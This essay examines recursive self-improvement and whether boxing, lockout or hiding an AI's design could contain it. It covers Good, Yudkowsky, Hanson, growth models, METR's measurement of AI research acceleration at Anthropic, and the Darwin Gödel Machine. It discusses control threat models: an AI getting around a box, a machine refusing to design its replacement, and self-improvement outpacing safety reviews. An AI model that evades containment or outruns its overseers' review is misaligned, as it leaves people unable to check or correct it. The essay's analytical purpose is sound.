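# Recursive self-improvement, and whether an AI can be contained by boxing it or hiding its design from it

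## What recursive self-improvement, a seed AI and a box are

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI produces a more capable AI, which then uses its greater ability to produce an even more capable one. Researchers have discussed the idea since the 1950s, mainly because it could let machines quickly surpass human ability and keep improving. Full recursive self-improvement remains hypothetical. AI companies now give their models a growing share of programming and research, but people still do part of the work.

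People new to the idea often ask why, if a self-improving AI is dangerous, its makers could not simply lock up the part that does the improving, or hide that part from the AI. The answer depends on what the AI is made of. The proposal assumes that an identifiable part does the improving, which fits the machines theorists imagined around 2000 better than it fits the neural networks companies train today. It also assumes that the AI could not get around the lock by building a second AI. That was doubtful from the start, because the oldest version of the argument about self-improving AI concerns machines that design other machines.

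### The intelligence explosion and the seed AI

The British mathematician Irving John Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

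His first step is fairly secure. If people can design an ultraintelligent machine, and that machine is better at design than people are, then it should be able to design a machine better than itself. But an explosion needs many such steps, and they will shrink unless each gain in intelligence brings a comparable gain in the ability to design the next machine. The philosopher David Chalmers later named this assumption the proportionality thesis (Yampolskiy, 2015, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*). Disputes over growth models are largely about whether it holds.

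Good expected the change to be abrupt. In an earlier lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) supposed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near some critical size, so there would be only a short time between having no very good machine and having a great many. This was partly why he favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

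He also wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often drop this condition. Yampolskiy, for example, quotes the passage but stops just before those words. The condition is a strange one to rely on, because the machine itself would have to tell us how to restrain it.

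Good did not specify what sort of machine would do all this. The American theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had in mind what he called a "seed AI". In a mailing-list exchange, *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) said he had coined the term and stood by a short definition, an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. His correspondent reasonably asked what "understand" could mean for a program.

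Three years later, Yudkowsky (2002) gave a fuller answer in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, describing understanding of code as a matter of degree. At the lowest level, a program can transform code without affecting the underlying algorithm, which hardly counts as understanding. At the next level, it can relate code to its purpose. For example, programmers can build a stack, a list from which the newest item is always removed first, as a chain of linked items or as a single block of memory. An AI at this level would understand what the two versions have in common. Yudkowsky judged that even this was beyond the AI of the day. At the highest level, an AI could connect a general idea of intelligence to its view of its own thinking, and connect that view to particular lines of source code. It could then invent a new mental process and fit it in.

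He drew a contrast with the human brain, which natural selection built through small, separate changes. Selection cannot coordinate many changes at once. His example was the genetic code, in which 64 three-letter "words" specify only twenty amino acids and a stop signal. Evolution has never reassigned a spare word to a new amino acid, because doing so would break almost everything that relies on the old meaning unless millions of other changes came with it. Engineers routinely make coordinated changes, and an AI with access to its own code might make them to itself.

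Yudkowsky distinguished recursive self-improvement from weaker kinds of feedback. In a weakly self-improving process, whatever makes the improvements stays roughly constant while the material it works on grows. Human brains, for example, have stayed much the same while human knowledge has accumulated, and each discovery has made others easier. In a strongly self-improving process, the additions also improve whatever produces them. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to begin weak, with its programmers doing nearly all the useful work for a long while. He thought recursive self-improvement would come only after somebody had solved the problem of building a general intelligence.

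### Learning, self-modification, self-improvement and successors

Much confusion about locking or hiding "the improving part" comes from failing to distinguish four things that an AI might do. The most familiar is learning. Good's 1959 definition says that an organisation with an aim and a procedure for reaching it learns if it uses experience to modify the procedure in ways that tend to improve it. The method of modification is itself a procedure, which Good called type II, and improving that method is type II learning. Higher types of learning can be defined in the same way.

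Self-modification is any change a system makes to its own code, goals or weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training), whether or not the change is an improvement. Yampolskiy gives the example of computer viruses that continually rewrite their own code to escape detection, which improves nothing because the underlying algorithm stays the same. Self-improvement requires the system to get better at something, and recursive self-improvement requires it to also get better at improving itself. In Yampolskiy's hardware example, a program that acquires more of the same kind of memory runs better but doesn't get better at improving itself, whereas a program that engineers a faster type of memory might.

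A successor is a separate AI that an AI designs or trains. The original may stay unchanged, so building a successor differs from self-improvement both in how it works and in the AI's motive for doing it. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) worried that a selfish machine might decline to design its own replacement. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Good wanted to start an intelligence explosion, so he treated the machine's reluctance as an obstacle, though a modern reader might see it as a safeguard. By Yampolskiy's stricter test, growing larger would not be enough to make the process recursive.

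A chess program can learn from its games. After each game, a fixed rule adjusts the numbers the program uses to evaluate positions, and its play improves. This is learning in Good's sense, but it is self-modification only in a weak sense, because programmers wrote the rule and decided in advance which numbers it could change. The program improves itself at chess and may come to beat every living player, but it doesn't build a successor, and its skill at chess doesn't help it devise a better learning rule.

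A compiler is a harder case. It translates the source code that programmers write into instructions a processor can execute, and an optimizing compiler also makes the resulting program run faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can compile its own source code and produce a faster compiler. This resembles recursive self-improvement on a small scale, but the gains soon stop because a faster compiler mostly makes the same changes in less time, rather than better ones. As an illustration, not a measurement, Yampolskiy suggests a gain of perhaps 20 per cent on the first pass, 3 per cent on the second and none after a few more. Yudkowsky refused to call such gains self-improvements because an optimizing compiler changes the low-level instructions and leaves the program's design constant. If they do count, the compiler has improved its own speed by producing a replacement copy, without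 learning anything from experience.

A model that writes the training code for the next model helps make a successor, but it does not learn or modify itself, because its own weights stay the same. This is recursive self-improvement only if the new model is more capable and uses that extra capability to do a better job on the one after, so one generation is not enough to tell. If people still choose the ideas and approve the runs, they are part of the loop. Yampolskiy classes such mixed teams as "indirect" recursive improvement, and doubts that "self-improvement" is the right term while the human members stay unenhanced. He also questions the word "self" because most of the original source code may be gone after several generations, which makes it unclear what has been improving. He suggests keeping the initials RSI but reading them as "recursive source-code improvement".

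### From source code to trained weights

His suggestion fits hand-written programs well but current AI less well, because source code is only one layer of a current system and accounts for rather little of its ability.

Ordinary code is instructions that programmers write and can read. In a neural network, a modest amount of code specifies how a very large set of numbers, called weights, combine to turn an input into an output, and the weights determine how the network behaves. A training run is the long computation that sets the weights. A program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. After training, developers usually surround the model with a scaffold, an ordinary program that gives it prompts, memory and tools such as a web browser.

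Theorists pictured a seed AI whose mind was more or less its code. Reading the code would show how the AI reasoned, and an edit would take effect as soon as the program restarted. A trained network's code, by contrast, reveals almost nothing about how the network plays chess or writes a letter. That ability lies in the weights, which mix what an older program would have kept separate as instructions and stored facts. Researchers can interpret parts of a network, but nobody can yet read a whole one the way a programmer reads a program.

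"Rewriting oneself" has come to mean several different things. An AI might alter its weights directly, but it would need to know which ones to alter, and checking that the change had damaged nothing else could be about as complicated as the weights themselves. It might instead rewrite the code that governs training. This is fairly ordinary software engineering, but it has no effect until a new training run, which costs at least tens of millions of dollars for a leading model and produces a successor with new weights. Or it might rewrite its scaffold, which is cheap and takes effect immediately but leaves the weights unchanged.

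How much of the older argument survives this is disputed. *Seed AI*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, has cautioned that neural networks may have a much harder time improving themselves than a program built for the purpose. One reply is that the weights resemble compiled code, and that the true source is the training code, which an AI can improve like any other code. That seems right, but each round of improvement now takes a large amount of computing. The reply therefore supports the possibility of recursive self-improvement better than it supports the speed that Yudkowsky's readers came to expect.

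In 2022, Soares and Bensinger, two researchers close to Yudkowsky, looked back on the change in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* They wrote from the perspective of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the later name of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky had worked on seed AI. In 2003, they recall, deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) did not work, and nothing else worked very well. It was reasonable to guess that progress would require an understanding of intelligence, and that anyone who had it could build a small, clean AI and let it take over the hard work of improving itself. Instead, people got a great deal of intelligence out of comparatively brute-force methods while understanding little of it. Soares and Bensinger concede that MIRI was slow to anticipate this. Soares recalls that in January 2015 he put the chance of deep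 learning "going all the way" at between 10 and 40 per cent.

Soares and Bensinger do not concede the main argument. They think its important conclusion was that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly improve until it left humans far behind, and that seed AI was only one way of getting there. Their large revision is that people might now stumble into a dangerously capable AI before it has done much self-improvement. A commenter on the essay objects that this makes the past look neater than it was, because the Singularity Institute intended to build a seed AI. The commenter appears to be right about the history, since the 2002 chapter presents seed AI as a new approach to making artificial intelligence and advises people who want to follow it. But Good's work supports Soares and Bensinger on the larger point, because his intelligence explosion did not require a machine that could read its own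 source code. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and to learn from reinforcement, much as a child does.

### Lockout, hiding the design and boxing

The newcomer's proposal combines two restraints, and writers on the subject usually discuss a third. Lockout prevents an AI from reading or changing its own code and weights. Hiding the design prevents it from knowing how it is built. Boxing, also called confinement or containment, restricts the AI's contact with the outside world, which it can affect only through chosen, limited channels. Often a person called a gatekeeper decides what it may receive, send or do. An AI restricted to answering questions is called an oracle.

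An AI can easily have one of these without the others. An AI under lockout may know its general design well from thousands of published papers on networks like itself, yet be unable to change any of its weights. An AI that knows nothing of its design might still have permission to overwrite its own files. It could then change itself only by trial and error, which is a poor method, though natural selection produced humans in a similar way. A boxed AI may have full knowledge of its design and full access to its code, and could redesign itself completely without sending anything out.

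It is uncertain how far a seed AI could improve itself inside a box. Yampolskiy lists as an open problem whether recursive self-improvement can happen in an isolated system or needs access to the internet, people or other AIs. If it does need them, whoever controls that access would also control the pace of improvement. He also asks whether people could pause the process at a chosen level of intelligence and have the AI wait for further instructions.

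The choice of restraint matters for the model that writes training code for the next one. Lockout would not affect its work, because it needs no access to its own weights. Hiding the details of its own construction might hinder it a little, but general knowledge of how to train networks would do nearly as well. It does need computers and data to run the code, and a box can withhold those. Good, who wanted such machines built early, recommended the opposite of hiding the design. In his 1962 essay, he planned to educate the machine, "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

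All three restraints limit what an AI can do or know, and its makers could apply them without knowing its goals. An AI is aligned if it has the goals its makers intend, and it would remain aligned without any restraints. Good saw the difference between restraint and alignment early. In 1959 he wrote that whether the explosion led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was "to give them the aim of serving human beings". By 1965 he was asking for both docility and a means of control, and he expected docility to provide the means of control.

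Boxing a misaligned AI does not correct its goals. An aligned AI would not need a box, but its makers would have to know that it was aligned, and if it improved itself, they would have to establish this again after every rewrite. Yampolskiy points out that a proof of safety applies only to specific source code, so each new version needs a new proof. He suspects that proving a slightly altered program safe would be easier than starting from scratch. That would help if the changes were small, but recursive self-improvement, as he defines it, may replace the whole algorithm more than once.

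## Could a self-improving AI outpace its programmers?

The argument that a self-improving AI could outpace its programmers has four premises: AI systems can do the work of improving AI; a better AI does that work faster; the gains do not meet steeply diminishing returns or a bottleneck that a better AI cannot ease; and the system then changes faster than people can review it. If all four are true, the programmers will eventually be in charge of a system they have not had time to examine.

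Some of these premises are easier to accept than others. Engineers already use AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks and to write code for new systems, so AI can do part of the work, but how much of the rest it can do is unresolved. Few people deny that a better AI would do the work faster. Most of the dispute is about diminishing returns and bottlenecks. The premise about review gets less attention, although whether the programmers stay in control depends on it.

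### The condition for speeding up

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expresses the question about returns as a single relation, in which a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the optimisation power applied to it divided by its recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to get a further gain from a given effort. In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015), Benthall writes this as dI/dt = O/R and fairly objects that Bostrom gives no units for any of the quantities. The relation still helps show what the argument requires.

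While people do all the work, optimization power (O) hardly depends on the system's intelligence (I). Once the system helps, O rises with I. Benthall writes O = aI + b, where aI is the system's contribution and b is the programmers'. If recalcitrance stays at a constant k, then dI/dt = (aI + b)/k, and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead rises linearly with intelligence, the growth rate levels off at a constant number of points per year and there is no explosion, even though the AI contributes as much effort as before.

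Economists have a more exact version, in which capability A improves at a rate dA/dt = kA^r. If the exponent r is above 1, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, builds on a growth model by the economist Charles Jones to explain where r might come from. More researchers produce more ideas, though less than proportionally, because they duplicate one another's work. The number λ, at most 1, measures how much the extra researchers help. But ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and β measures how quickly.

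Suppose AI does all the research, the stock of computers is fixed, and "capability" means the amount of research labour each computer yields. Doubling capability then doubles the research workforce. This multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. In this model, r = 1 + λ − β. The percentage growth rate rises over time if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller.

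The feedback is much weaker with human researchers, because better technology does not directly produce more scientists. In Jones's model, technology keeps growing exponentially only if the population grows. An AI workforce removes that restriction, since each improvement in efficiency immediately adds workers. But the model with an AI workforce describes only a rise in the quantity of research labour, which is strictly an efficiency explosion, and nobody has a comparably clean model of gains in intelligence itself.

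Suppose the first doubling of an AI's capability takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes q times as long as the one before. In the growth model, q = 2^(1−r), so q is below 1 when the exponent r is above 1.

| q | Exponent r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 1.32 | 1.6 months | about 54 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 120 months |
| 1.25 | about 0.68 | 89 months | about 399 months |

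Ten doublings, which multiply capability by about a thousand, take four and a half, ten or thirty-three years, depending on q. The second doubling takes 9.6, 12 or 15 months, so early on an observer with imperfect tests of capability could easily mistake one case for another.

Suppose also that a safety review takes 3 months. At q = 0.8, the seventh doubling takes slightly more than 3 months, so the reviewers just keep up. Until then, about 47 months in, the process would seem comfortably slow. But the eighth doubling takes two and a half months, so the next version exists before the reviewers finish with the current one.

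The reviewers might use AI to shorten their own work, which helps to the extent that they can trust that AI. The makers could also wait for each review to finish, although a company with competitors would have a reason not to.

At q = 0.8, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 60 months, at which point capability would be infinite. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Something must intervene before then, and so far as anyone knows, no serious modeller expects capability to become literally infinite.

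*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* identifies a likely limit on self-improvement: the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI to the next. The standard equation treats feedback as instantaneous, but in practice it takes time to run experiments and train a successor. With a fixed generation time, growth can still be faster than exponential, but capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is. Such a singularity requires the generation time to fall rapidly towards zero.

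This makes a singularity less likely, but it helps the programmers less than one might expect. Suppose that in the example no doubling can take less than 3 months, because training takes that long. Ten doublings would then take about 56 months instead of 54. The delay becomes large only later, with the twentieth doubling arriving after 86 months instead of 59. A minimum generation time helps reviewers if it is at least as long as their review, and this one would let them just keep pace.

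Growth can also be alarmingly fast without leading to a singularity. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on. The sum of these times is infinite, so the growth curve has no vertical asymptote. But the first ten doublings take about 35 months, much less than in the case with q = 0.8. For people trying to supervise the process, the length of the next few doublings matters far more than whether the curve eventually becomes vertical.

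### Hanson and Yudkowsky on who gets ahead

The longest argument about this took place in 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog where Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson both wrote. Hanson doubted that a single project would race ahead of everyone else, but he thought that machine intelligence might make the world economy double in weeks or months, instead of the current fifteen years or so. People sometimes misremember the debate as one between fast and slow progress.

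Hanson argued that large advances have historically consisted mostly of many small ones, made by many firms that copy and buy from each other. A leading firm gains an advantage but rarely comes to dominate the economy. He also thought that a capable mind needs an enormous amount of particular knowledge about the world, which a clever new architecture would not supply. An AI project that tried to do everything for itself would therefore fall behind projects that traded with others.

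Yudkowsky replied that this history comes from a world in which nobody could improve the human brain itself. Firms trade readily because their products fit into a common economy, but two AIs with different designs might be unable to exchange parts of their minds. A leading project could also keep its discoveries to itself. His main evidence was human evolution. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and evolution had relatively little time to rework it, yet humans can do vastly more. He took this as a sign that returns to better brains were not diminishing steeply at that point.

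That inference is suggestive but weaker than it looks. Humans accumulate culture and chimpanzees barely do, so some of the gap in ability between them comes from thousands of generations of shared learning. The gap also doesn't show that improvements to a mind keep yielding high returns beyond the human level. Yudkowsky himself later treated this as an open empirical question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he asked how much more ability a mind gains when it uses its existing ability to make itself smarter.

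Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the argument in 2017, after DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Within three days it surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky thought this favoured the view that progress comes from a simple, powerful method rather than from slowly accumulating knowledge. Hanson replied that a program for one game, whose rules allow unlimited practice, gave little evidence about general intelligence.

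Large language models have not settled the debate for either side. They required huge quantities of text and computing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content and undermines the idea of a small team with one decisive insight. But a single general training method has produced systems that write software, translate and prove theorems, which Hanson's picture of many specialised tools did not lead people to expect.

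Hanson's view would only partly reassure the programmers. If many companies share the gains, no single AI gets an overwhelming lead, but an economy that doubled every month would still outpace everyone's safety reviews.

### Objections from the environment, data and hardware

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He claimed that intelligence is always fitted to particular problems and surroundings, so there is no general quantity for a machine to increase without limit. He added that a brain also depends on its body, upbringing and culture. People with exceptionally high IQs do not usually have exceptional achievements, which suggested to him that circumstances hold back their intelligence. He thought most human ability lies outside our heads, in books, tools and institutions,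 so a single AI could not redesign intelligence alone any more than a single clever person could.

Yudkowsky published a reply the same year. He accepted that no mind is best at every conceivable problem, but pointed out that the regularities of our particular universe make some minds much more widely capable than others. Humans are better than chimpanzees at a wide range of tasks for which neither species evolved. He thought IQ differences among humans are too small to show what a much larger difference in intelligence would do.

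Yudkowsky has the stronger argument here. Chollet's argument depends on general ability being of little use, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that humans, and no other species, have been to the Moon. His point about civilisation is more serious, since an AI would need tools, experiments and probably colleagues. But an AI company can supply all of these, and can run many copies of the AI to work as colleagues.

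Chollet also had a more quantitative objection. Science improves the tools that scientists use, so it already feeds back on itself. The number of scientists and the money they spend have grown exponentially, yet he judged that progress has been roughly linear. If so, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas has offset nearly all of the additional effort. Yudkowsky answered that scientists' brains have stayed the same throughout, which makes science only weakly self-improving in his earlier sense. That distinction is fair, but Chollet's observation is still evidence about β. Ideas do seem to get harder to find, and a better thinker has to improve faster than the problems get harder. Estimates of how fast science has progressed also depend on how one scores discoveries, and there is no agreed way to do that.

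Benthall's objection is more precise, because he asks how far an intelligent system could improve one ability it must have, prediction, by changing itself. He models the system as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for different hypotheses, and uses data to update them. It could predict better by calculating more accurately or faster, or by having a better prior or better data.

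Benthall argues that each of these either reaches a limit or depends on the outside world. A system's updates cannot be more than perfectly accurate, or run faster than its hardware permits. It cannot intelligently choose a better prior, because the prior is by definition what it believes before it has any evidence. Better data would help, but the system must collect it. He concludes that a system cannot cause an intelligence explosion by changing its algorithms alone, and that people worried about one should focus on policies governing access to data and storage.

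Benthall identifies real limits, but he doesn't show that present systems are near them. Perfect Bayesian updating over a rich set of hypotheses is far beyond any computer, so a system could keep improving its approximations for a very long time. His treatment of the prior is also too strict for neural networks. A network's architecture and training method work somewhat like a prior, and researchers regularly improve them by trying alternatives and measuring the results. Benthall would point out that this uses data, but an AI with a cluster of computers can generate that data.

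Benthall's conclusion holds for an isolated program with fixed hardware and data. Such a program is closer to Yudkowsky's seed AI than to anything at a modern company, where people buy chips and gather data for the AI because they want better models. Recalcitrance would then depend on how quickly hardware and data become more expensive, and Benthall is right that no one can work this out from the AI's design alone.

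### Compute as a bottleneck

Computing power (compute) limits AI research, and extra intelligence would not obviously remove that limit. Researchers have to train a model with a new method to find out whether it works. A company whose AI supplied a million researchers would still have the same number of chips to test their ideas on.

The effect of a bottleneck depends on how much of the work it covers. Suppose running experiments takes a fifth of the time in a research project, and AI cannot speed them up. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would go only five times as fast. Engineers apply the same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to computers with many processors.

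A less restrictive assumption is that labour and compute can partly substitute for each other. More researchers might design experiments that need less compute, notice failures sooner, or learn more from each result. If the pace of progress varied with the square root of labour times the square root of compute, four times as much research labour with the same compute would double the pace, and a hundred times as much labour would raise it tenfold. Economists disagree about how far this substitution can go, and it probably varies with the kind of research.

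People who expect an explosion usually reply that better algorithms let existing chips do more. The Forethought model includes this effect, and it allows progress to speed up without new hardware. But it treats computers only as a source of labour and leaves out the compute that experiments use, so it can't show whether experiments are the bottleneck. Settling that question requires measurements from inside the companies.

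### From lines of code to the pace of research

Early measurements mostly concerned programming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day as they had in earlier years. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Tom's Hardware pointed out that all the company's figures were self-reported and unaudited, and that they appeared days after it filed to go public. Those figures include results from an internal test in which models try to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the original speed in May 2025, and the unreleased Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

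Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used several standard economic models to estimate what an eightfold rise in code implies for research. All of them put the gain in a researcher's total output at more than twofold. This result depends heavily on his assumption that a line of new code is as good as a line of old code. He labelled the conclusion his own opinion and noted that others at METR disagreed. Even if he is right, research that needs compute as well as researchers would speed up by less.

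Surveying employees has not worked much better. In spring 2026, Anthropic reported a survey in which employees estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this means the company would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour without it, including meetings and thinking. It considers that very unlikely.

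A survey of AI users by METR (2026), which separated gains in speed from gains in value, suggests one reason people overestimate how much AI helps them. Someone with an AI assistant may take on many extra tasks that were not worth doing before, because the AI does them quickly. Each task goes much faster than it would by hand, but the team gains little. METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing the small sample and the way the company framed its questions.

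Anthropic tried a different measure in September 2026, an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The figure had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, with people supervising the work. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which is an obvious weakness. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If Claude finished its 26 per cent instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. But Claude might also greatly speed up work that a person leads, and the index would not capture that.

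A real change in pace can also come from something other than feedback. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose largely because Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

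### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked at the company from mid-August to late October. They examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and figures on AI use, and held about fifteen interviews.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.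 The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

That interval covers only some of the uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. The first explanation would weaken the finding considerably.

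The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that this might overstate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks is still increasing the pace.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, again with great uncertainty. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff polls suggested much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people using the most capable internal model thought they were about twelve times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months before. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people put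 little effort into them and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

A sceptic might attribute the jump to Anthropic using more compute, as people did with an earlier one. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* noted leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of larger models, in which case the gain might be temporary. METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration it found.

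This answers the simplest version of the criticism. Anthropic's training compute grew, but if it kept growing at its old rate, it can't easily explain why progress changed pace. It doesn't answer a subtler version, which is that running large numbers of AI agents also takes compute, so some of what METR attributes to AI may reflect a company's willingness to spend heavily on running it. That would still be feedback from AI to AI research, but the expense could eventually limit it.

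Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that disclosing the causes "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". His reasoning bears on the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. McCandlish evidently believes that competitors could copy the methods, as Hanson would expect, and he is withholding them, as Yudkowsky expected a leader to do.

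Anthropic started the process and invited METR in. METR accepts no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. The sale could bias the company in either direction, since rapid progress attracts investors but also worries regulators.

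In at least one case, METR was less reassuring than its host, Anthropic. Anthropic's public risk report in August had acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below twofold and the company said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

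The November finding and Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 are closer than they appear. In the card, the company found no sustained doubling of pace due to AI, and Zvi gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 per cent of the rise, AI alone took it to about 1.7. METR's central guess is therefore also short of a doubling due to AI, though its range extends well beyond that. Ajeya Cotra of METR nonetheless thought, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

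A single doubling in the pace of research is not enough for an explosion, which needs each generation of AI to shorten the time to the next. If AI assistance made research twice as fast once and then stopped adding to it, doublings that used to take 12 months would take 6 from then on, which corresponds to q = 1 after a single step. Comparing two periods is not enough to establish that the time between generations keeps shrinking. Zvi notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but allows that the estimates may be wrong or that bottlenecks may appear.

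METR looked for such bottlenecks and found no evidence that algorithms, data or compute for training and experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. People at Anthropic told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting them rather than by working fully autonomously, although there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. If that happens, human labour will limit research less, and compute will be the main remaining constraint.

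## Which part of an AI system does the improving?

A company that wanted to contain the self-improving part of an AI would first have to identify it, and several parts could be involved. Engineers can improve an AI by rewriting the prompts and scaffold around a model, changing the data and rewards that shape its weights, rewriting the training code or the network's architecture, or designing better chips. They have begun to give AI some of this work at every level, although they have gone much further with scaffolds than with chips. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) surveys 1,250 papers and sorts them by what the AI improves and how much of the process runs without people. It finds that names such as "self-refining" and "self-evolving" obscure both.

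### From proof to testing

The Gödel machine has no separate part that does the improving. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 2003 as a program that works on a task while searching for proofs about its own code. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, surroundings, code and utility (a measure of how well it is doing). It may replace any of its code, including the code that searches for proofs, but only after proving that making the change now will bring more expected utility than keeping the old code and searching further.

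The proof must account for anything the new version might later do, including rewriting itself again. A single theorem therefore covers the change, changes to how the machine makes changes, and every level above that. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as collapsing all the higher levels into one. Schmidhuber's design needs no second program to supervise the first. If its axioms are true, the machine never makes a change that it should have expected to be harmful.

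Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is useful, because such proofs are almost never available for complicated programs. Giving a coding agent an extra tool, for example, may help it or confuse it, depending on how the developers trained its model, and no known theorem settles which. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore drops the proof and tests each change instead.

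The system starts with one agent, made up of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, a fixed program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version then attempts some programming tasks. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score has fallen. Keeping weaker agents helped, since the best agent on one benchmark descends from two that did worse than their parents.

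After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in Python software. The original agent had solved 20 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The new features were fairly ordinary, such as editing part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best. When the researchers had the original agent make all the changes, progress soon slowed, which suggests the later agents were also better at improving agents.

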